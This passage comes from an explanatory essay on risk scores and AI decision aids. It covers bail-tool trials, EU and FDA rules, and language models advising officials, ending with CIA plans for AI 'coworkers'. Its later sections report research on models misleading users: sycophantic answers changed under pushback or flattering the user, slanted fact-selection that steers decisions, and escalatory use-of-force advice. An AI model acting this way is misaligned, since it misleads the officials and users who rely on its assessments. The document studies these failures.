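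Kent would not have objected to how Kentucky divided the work. Analysts built the checklist, and elected politicians decided how much risk was acceptable and used the tool to pass that decision on to the judges. But the recommendation would probably have had much the same effect if the analysts had picked the cut-off themselves, and that should worry a designer.

### Trials of the Public Safety Assessment

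Most courts that adopted risk scores introduced recommendations with them. One widely used example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, whose development was funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to give a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Each area then turns the scores into a recommendation, using a formula that reflects local laws and values. The PSA therefore makes the same division as Kentucky did, but the judge gets both parts on one printout.

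| Place | What judges saw | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013 | A risk level, with a recommendation if it was low or moderate | A risk level without a recommendation |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, 2017–2019 | PSA scores and a recommendation | Neither |
| Four counties in Utah | PSA scores and a recommendation | Neither |
| A large mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Scores and a recommendation from a local tool | Decisions based on the tool's scores alone |

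The Dane County trial was the first randomized test of such a tool on real cases. Court staff printed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on decisions. The judge released 705 of 943 defendants on a signature, without cash bail, when the PSA was withheld, and 705 of 948 when it was provided.

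A judge could follow the PSA's recommendations more often without changing these totals, because the PSA recommended cash bail for some defendants and release on a signature for others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data. They found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. The judge did not become better at picking out the defendants who would miss court or commit a crime if released on a signature.

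The final results, in Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), confirm that the PSA shifted decisions towards the recommendations. The shifts were modest but statistically significant. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities stayed about the same.

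Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. The scores did not distinguish risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and they estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect advice about bail could hardly have reduced crime.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suspect that the early analysis misstates the PSA's effect in regular use. Only one judge took part and saw the PSA in only half of the cases. People like to work consistently, so a judge who often has to decide without a tool may pay it less attention even when it is available. Raji and Liu support this with models and simulations rather than observations of judges, but a county that adopted the PSA for every case could well see larger shifts.

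The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 cases, and its judges were much harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives the raw counts. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who had not seen the PSA agreed in about 20% of cases, and judges who had seen it agreed in about 28%. When the PSA recommended something stricter, judges waived cash bail about 15% of the time, whether or not they had seen it.

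The PSA therefore made Utah's judges more lenient when it recommended leniency and hardly affected them otherwise. This is consistent with a recommendation to release shielding a judge from blame, and the relative increase is close to Kentucky's. But the judges got the scores and the recommendation together, so some may simply have learned that a defendant was safer than they had thought.

The Utah paper also objects to risk scores in general. A score usually estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, and people tend to read a high score as a recommendation to step in. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest without cash bail and a 39% chance with it, and another has a 20% chance without it and an 8% chance with it. The first defendant has the higher score, but bail would reduce the second defendant's risk far more. Judges need the probability under each option.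 Kent let analysts provide this kind of estimate on request, but most courtroom tools leave it out. Imai and colleagues propose a framework for weighing the options this way but have not built a tool that does it.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) covers 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city where 62 judges saw both scores and a recommendation. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant, 54% of those to detain one, and 18% overall.

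A judge might overrule the tool out of leniency or because they think the score is wrong for that defendant. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared how many of those people missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order would get the same result as the algorithm.

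Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of them would have done better to pick their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

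Kent left the choice to policymakers partly because they know things the analyst does not. The best judges in this city apparently knew things the algorithm did not. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm considered, and less weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

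These results are a warning about discretion, but they don't show that the tool should have recommended anything. Every judge saw a recommendation, so the study doesn't show how they would have decided with scores alone. It also measures their performance only by how well they prevented misconduct at a given release rate. That is reasonable in this city, where bail judges may not legally pursue other goals, but most policymakers have to weigh several goals.

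In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA every time would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The PSA's scores may have been poor there, but the two studies also tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations that had the county's decision threshold built in, while Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the scores ranked people. A tool can rank defendants well and still give bad recommendations if its threshold is too strict, and a court that received only the scores could set a better one.

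Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on AI in judges' decisions. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often overrule the tools and show no sign of over-relying on them. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found fewer people jailed where courts used such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time.

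"Modest" seems fair for these tools as a whole. But the review relies on interim results from Dane County and does not cite the Kentucky study. A recommendation can also have considerable influence even when judges often overrule it. Just below Kentucky's cut-off, the law's recommendation against money bail raised the number of lenient decisions by about a third, though judges still set money bail in roughly 70% of cases.

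### When a score counts as the decision

A company that sells scores can argue that only its customers make decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument after a lender turned down a loan applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal which facts it used and how it weighted them, calling these a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to the businesses that made the decisions.

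The applicant relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A German court asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be such a decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating the probability that someone will repay is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

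The Court worried that there would be a gap in people's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. Xu and Dean use the term "accountability laundering" for a similar problem, in which an algorithm's designer controls a decision that someone else must answer for.

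The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. The Court let the German court decide whether German law provided a valid exception. In a later case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an agency actually used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

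Under this test, a company's legal position depends on how its customers behave. The same score could be a decision at one bank but not at another. The Court did not say how strong "strongly" has to be, and rates of agreement may be a poor guide to how heavily someone relies on a score. Bail hearings in Wisconsin illustrate the difficulty, although the GDPR does not apply to them. The judge there agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, and in about 70% without seeing it.

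### "Preparatory" tools in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk rules if it only performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment and poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act's examples of preparatory tasks are simple ones, such as indexing files, searching them and translating documents. A system that followed Kent by giving a judge or banker an estimate without a recommendation would seldom qualify, because the estimate is meant to influence the outcome.

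The exception also never covers a listed system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their behaviour, reliability or finances. A credit score does this, so its maker can't avoid the high-risk rules by leaving out a recommendation to refuse the loan. A river flood forecast doesn't profile anyone, so this restriction would not apply to it.

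The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight treat information and advice alike. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, especially when it provides "information or recommendations" for a human decision. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

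The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on that date.

### Scores, lists and single answers in American medicine

American law on medical software draws a different line. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, even if it recommends a treatment. To qualify, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the doctor does not rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images or certain other signals.

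In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued guidance on how it interprets the exemption. It revised the guidance, which is not legally binding, in January 2026.

| What the software gives a doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score for a specific disease | A regulated device | May avoid the requirements in some cases, such as long-term heart risk |
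| A list of options, ranked or not | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| A single recommendation | A regulated device | May avoid the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A warning of an emergency such as sepsis | A regulated device | A regulated device |

The 2022 version almost reversed Kent's rule. Software counted as a device if it gave a patient's probability of having a particular disease and left the doctor to decide what to do, but it could be exempt if it ranked the possible treatments. The FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to over-rely on a single, specific output than on a list of options, and it put risk scores in the same category as a single diagnosis. It also thought that doctors in an emergency have too little time to question the software's output.

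This argument has some merit, but a list is not clearly safer. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, doctors often improved on a poor single recommendation but tended to pick an option from a poor list. The 2022 guidance also gave developers a reason to replace a probability with a list of treatments, and the list could tell the doctor less about the patient.

The 2026 version is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add inappropriate treatments just to offer a list. The doctor must still be able to see the basis for the recommendation.

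The developer will usually be the first to decide when only one option is appropriate. That may be easy when only one drug can cure a patient's infection. It is harder for someone like the cancer patient in the sepsis experiment, who wanted to go home to his family. A developer who assumed that every patient's goal was to survive might miss a second treatment that his doctor might consider appropriate.

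## Language models as assessors, in tests and in intelligence agencies

Most of the tools in courts and hospitals put a score, a list or a single recommendation on a screen, so a designer can follow Kent's rule on output by deleting a line. The rule is much harder to apply to language models, which write in paragraphs, choose which facts to include and answer follow-up questions. Most will also recommend an action to anyone who asks.

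Suppose the river district replaces its tool with a language model and instructs it never to recommend anything. When an official asks about the coming storm, the model might reply that the river has a 13% chance of topping the levee and that releasing water prevented a flood in a similar storm ten years ago. It might instead give the same chance and add that the release ten years ago left farmers short of water all summer. Both replies are accurate and neither contains a recommendation, but the official is more likely to open the gates after reading the first.

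The official can also get round the instruction. If the model declines to say what the district should do, the official can ask what most flood engineers would do. The answer is a judgement about engineers, and it is useful because their opinion is evidence about which option is best. But an official who reads that nine engineers in ten would open the gates has in effect received a recommendation. Officials could have asked Kent's analysts the same question, but a board reviewed every estimate before officials received it, whereas nobody reviews a model's reply before the official reads it.

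### Wording and the choice of facts

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's written analysis changes people's decisions. The 162 participants reported medical training or clinical experience, and each answered about six questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question, they chose an answer, read an analysis that one of eight language models had written in advance, and could then change their answer.

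The analyses raised accuracy overall, from 45.7% to 57.5%. GPT-5.1's analyses moved people from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6% of cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. Changes from right to wrong averaged 2.8% of cases across the eight models.

One question concerned a patient with a build-up of earwax who reported hearing well. A participant who had chosen the right answer changed it after reading that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. The passage made no recommendation, but its mention of a possible harm from leaving the wax alone seems to have been enough to change the participant's answer.

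Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's own answer was wrong, and 5.6% of the time even when the model's answer was right. Some might have changed their minds on a second look without any AI, but no group in the experiment reconsidered the question unaided. The experiment also didn't compare analyses that named an answer with analyses that withheld it. The results suggest that a model can mislead people even when its own answer is right, but they don't show how much withholding the answer would help.

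Cheng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the facts. They had another language model play two readers, one told to reason by the rules of probability and the other to show common human biases. If the two readers choose different answers after reading the same analysis, something in it probably appeals to a biased reader. In one version of the test, every model wrote from the same pool of facts, while in the other each model chose its own facts.

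| Model that wrote the analysis | Readers disagreed, same facts for every model | Readers disagreed, model chose the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 18.0% |

For the first three models, wording alone caused little disagreement among readers. Disagreement was four to fourteen times as common when the model also chose the facts. The Llama model is much smaller, and its wording led readers to disagree even when the facts were fixed.

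These readers were simulations, and a model told to act biased may not err the way an official does. The shared facts also came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, so they may simply have been clearer than the facts the other models found themselves. Still, the result suggests that a designer who bans recommendations and asks for a neutral tone, but lets a capable model choose the facts, may leave the larger part of the problem unsolved.

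In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, readers have some protection because they start with a correct idea of how common floods are, and the maker of a flood gauge can only choose what the gauge reveals. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) add framing to the model, which can remove that protection by letting the writer first use words to shift the reader's starting belief.

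Official A's case shows how much difference this could make. With a correct starting belief, A would empty the archive on at most half of all stormy weekends. Now suppose the gauge's maker first sends A a vivid and accurate history of the street's worst floods, which leads A to believe that the street floods on 15% of stormy weekends instead of 10%. The maker can then build a gauge that warns on about 74% of stormy weekends. A still takes each warning to mean a 20% risk, just enough to act on, when the true risk is about 14%. A's average loss is 0.64 a weekend, compared with 0.4 without a gauge. A reader with the correct starting belief would never do worse on average with a gauge than without one.

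Users also influence models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), each model read a scenario and chose between a safe option and a gamble. Some versions described the outcomes as gains, and others described the same outcomes as losses. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards with further information, up to a limit that varied by round and was at most four.

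The extra information rarely removed the effect of the wording. Across 18 combinations of a model and a card limit above zero, the gap between the two wordings shrank to within ten percentage points in only 2, while 10 still showed a clear effect and 6 were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. An earlier study had found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording, so the problem depends on the model.

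An official who asks how many houses a release of water would save might therefore get different advice from one who asks how many would still flood. Kent's rule could help, because the models in this test were making choices, and wording may affect a probability estimate less than a choice. The researchers advise testing the particular model and prompt with the question worded in more than one way.

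### Advice on the use of force

People can measure a model's leaning towards one kind of action by asking it for recommendations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, using 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different pairs of countries into each scenario to produce more than 66,000 questions, and asked seven models what the country should do.

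When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven models recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The models rarely refused to answer. The highest refusal rate for any of these countries was just over 4%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet advising Russia.

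Some scenarios suited only certain countries, which could have caused part of the difference. But the results stayed much the same when the researchers used only scenarios that all five countries shared. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) reports a similar pattern for eight models, with France also receiving more escalatory advice. *Hawkish AI?* (Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek answered like the models most prone to escalation.

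The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show that any model recommended force too often, but it can show how the models differ. When threatening force was also an option, the smallest Llama model chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than a larger Llama model. A ministry that bought the smaller model, perhaps to save money, would have unknowingly bought a more aggressive adviser. However, the differences between models were statistically significant only in the scenarios about escalation. All seven models also date from 2024, and the much stronger models that have replaced them may have different leanings.

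The gap between countries may arise because models' advice on what a government should do is partly a prediction of what it would do. A model learns from records of how states have behaved and what people have written about them. If those texts often describe Washington using force, a model asked how the United States should respond may partly be predicting how it will. Such a recommendation would be a poor guide for an official who wants to know whether to break with past policy. Jensen and colleagues also suspect that the training data causes the gap, but they draw no firm conclusion.

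The list of options also changed the advice. Every model recommended a major intervention less often when it could choose a limited one. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to recommend force when the alternative was to do nothing, but mostly switched to threats when the researchers added that option. An official who drafts the list can therefore get a milder or harsher recommendation without changing the model or its instructions.

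Jensen and Atalan warn in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* that a decision-support tool may recommend coercion with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Withholding the recommendation would remove that danger, but it might also hide a bias toward coercion. An official who reads "use force" can ask why, but has less reason to question an account that describes the other side's troop movements at length and leaves out its offer of talks. To look for this bias, researchers could ask each model how likely the other side is to back down, then ask again with the countries' names swapped and compare the probabilities.

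### Sycophancy

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. An analyst who politicizes intelligence by shading an estimate to suit a minister makes the same mistake, and both can do so without recommending anything. If an official writes "I'm sure the levee will hold, but what are the odds?" and the model puts the chance of failure at 8% when it would have told anyone else 13%, it has misled the official while following Kent's rule against recommendations.

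*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with three tests, applied at different stages of a model's training. In the first, the model answers a factual question, the user disagrees, and the researchers count how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one. In the second, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports, for example in politics. The third tests for flattery of the user's self-image.

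*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that early research with the second kind of test found that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did. It also describes recent work by Myra Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships, which found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than other people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 Nature article which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

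The first test is the closest to what happened to the CIA's analysts over Iraq, when officials kept challenging the judgements they disliked. Suppose a tool has made ten correct judgements about a proposed dam, five in favour of the minister's plan and five against it. The minister challenges only the five against it, and the tool withdraws a correct answer one time in five when challenged. On average it will withdraw one of those five and none of the others, even if the minister asks every question in good faith.

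A tool that never changed its answer would be no better. The minister may know that a survey team has found a fault under the site, and the tool should take this into account. It should ignore a challenge that adds no information. A developer can check this by having a user object, without offering new facts, first that the probability is too high and then that it is too low, and seeing whether it changes.

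Kent's remedy for slanted analysis was to keep analysts from working under policymakers. This separation does less to prevent slant in a language model. A ministry could buy its tool from a company with no interest in the dam, and the tool might still agree with the minister because it is responding to the conversation, not to an employer.

Software allows a separation that Kent could not have arranged for people. The ministry could send the question to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the minister's messages. This copy would need what Kent called guidance, such as the site, the deadline and the options under consideration, but not which option the minister prefers. A human analyst who learns a minister's plans in detail also learns what the minister hopes for. The ministry could fairly easily leave those hopes out of a written request, although the choice of options may still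 reveal some of them.

Sycophancy is also easier to detect than politicization. A developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, vary only the politics of the person asking, and measure how the answers differ.

### What an instruction can remove

An instruction to withhold recommendations removes a sentence that can strongly influence the reader's decision. In Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment, clinicians followed a biased model when it recommended calling the police, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. But that model could show only one of two fixed messages. A model that writes its own analysis can favour an option in other ways, which the instruction does not cover.

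A developer could test whether such an instruction works by having the model write about the reservoir, the sandbags and waiting without recommending any of them, then asking readers which option they think the model favours. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. If readers did much better, the prose might be revealing the model's preference. But they might also be inferring it from the facts, since a 6% chance of flooding is clearly lower than 15%. A second group should therefore see only a plain table of the probabilities and costs. If readers of the prose named the model's favourite more often than readers of the table did, the writing would be giving them clues beyond the facts themselves.

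The designer could also take the choice of facts away from the model. A fixed form might require, for each option, the chance of a flood, the cost, the people affected and the main reason the estimate could be wrong. The model would fill in every field, whether or not the answer made the option look good. Whoever drew up the form would still influence the decision, but openly and in the same way for every user. A form suits a recurring decision like the river district's much better than a crisis nobody foresaw.

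The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests a more flexible approach. It observes that a finished intelligence report leaves out the most important parts of the analyst's work, such as the rival explanations considered and the doubts about sources. AI tools could record all of this in a searchable log, which the agency could deliver instead of a summary and others could audit. An official could then look up why the analyst rejected an explanation. A busy official, like Blackwill with his fifteen-hour days, would probably ask a language model to summarize the log instead, and the model would again choose the facts. But a rival department could check the model's choices against the full log, which a finished report doesn't allow.

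### "Emergent Intelligence"

Some people in and around the CIA want AI to do far more than inform. In December 2025, the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published one such proposal, *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025). A retired CIA officer who had directed a unit on the agency's digital future wrote it with two strategists from that unit. A notice on the essay states that the views are their own and not the government's.

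The essay describes three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive work and processes large amounts of data, while officers check the results. In the second, it becomes a collaborator that combines many sources and generates data to fill the gaps between them. In the third, it is a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, develops strategies, and finds and exploits openings to influence adversaries. People keep oversight, ethical judgement and the final decision.

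The second phase would already cause trouble, because data a model generates to fill a gap are guesses, and an official who could not tell them from a satellite photograph would be badly informed even if nobody recommended anything. The third phase goes beyond what Kendall wanted, as well as Kent. Kendall wanted analysts to explain which factors officials could change, but the system in the essay would choose among those factors and begin to change them.

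Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that this blurs the line between analysing events and advocating a policy or an operation. He cites official guidance that intelligence agencies inform decisions and do not make policy recommendations, and Directive 203's ban on analysis shaped for advocacy. He would welcome AI tools that improve sourcing, clarify uncertainty and test assumptions, but he fears that the profession will drift from there into intervention and influence.

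The essay is about the whole CIA, which has always carried out operations as well as written analysis. A plan for a covert operation is not a policy recommendation to the president, and Directive 203 does not govern it. So the third phase need not break any rule, provided the people and machines that design operations do not also assess how things are going.

But the essay proposes merging these jobs. It would replace the usual sequence of collecting, analysing and delivering intelligence with one continuous process, in which the same teams of people and AI plan an intervention, assess the results and adjust. In the ceasefire example, the team that arranged the threat to cut off the leader's fuel would also tell the president whether he was about to sign. McLaughlin warned that people who have to make a policy succeed become optimistic about it. Leaving the final decision to a person would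 not solve this, because that person would rely on the team's account of its own work. Russo's objection is strongest here, and it concerns Kent's rule on organisation at least as much as his rule on output.

Other contributors to the CIA's publications also express their own views, not the agency's. Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a delegation in *AI and Expertise*. Decision-makers cannot attend a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile site, so they delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. On this description they do not hand over the choice, which is Kent's position. But if the service passes some of the interpretation to a language model, decision-makers depend on a second delegation that they may know nothing about. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about agencies failing to change.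 *Software-Defined Intelligence* argues for changing the whole craft of intelligence and warns that the agencies may otherwise become obsolete.

### AI "coworkers" at the CIA

The agency's plans, as its leaders describe them, are closer to the essay's first two phases. In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said they would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity, compare drafts with the standards for analysis and flag trends for people to review. He added that they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

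Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reported only that AI had generated it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that AI had written it without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. Even the stronger descriptions don't specify whether a person chose the question, checked the text or decided who should receive it.

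Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, so the AI coworkers will help to make judgments. Ellis's list of tasks does not include recommending policy. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made a similar distinction in a June speech. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Neither man said whether the tools would refuse if an analyst or an official asked them what the United States should do.

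The CIA's leaders have differed slightly on where to draw the line around judgments. Lakshmi Raman, speaking as the agency's chief AI officer, said that people will continue to make critical decisions, assess risks and determine intent, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Many key judgments assess a risk or what a foreign leader intends. The two statements are compatible if the AI writes a draft and an analyst decides whether to accept it.

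Much then depends on when the analyst sees the draft. Most of the trauma doctors in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment had formed an opinion before the AI's recommendation appeared, and they seldom made a mistake by following it. An analyst who opens a file and finds the key judgments already written has no opinion of their own to compare them with. The CIA could ask analysts to write down their own conclusion and its probability before they see the draft. That would take up some of the time the tools are meant to save, but it would produce a record of how often the draft changed an analyst's mind, and in which direction.

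The wider rules leave room for AI to do more. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026, which covers defence and national security agencies, as seeking faster adoption of advanced AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the memorandum did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires. The same report says that under the Pentagon's revised principles for selecting battle targets, AI would initiate an action while people monitor it. Until now, people have initiated the action. A system that acts first has already made the choice, so withholding a recommendation would not protect anyone.

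The public accounts of the CIA's tools omit most of what an outsider would need to judge them, including the subject of the AI-generated report, the model that wrote it, the instructions the model received and how the report's accuracy compared with an analyst's. They also omit how the coworkers will compare drafts with the agency's standards, which may turn out to be the coworkers' most sensitive task.

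Ellis himself led the internal review, which agreed that the 19 reports Ratcliffe withdrew or revised in February fell short of those standards, according to the CIA (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected the reports. A tool that applied the written standards evenly could protect analysts by holding welcome and unwelcome drafts to the same test. But if the agency gave the tool those 19 reports as examples of bias, it might learn to flag their subjects instead of their faults. Analysts would then meet the objection while drafting, without an official having to phone them or send an email that could later be published.
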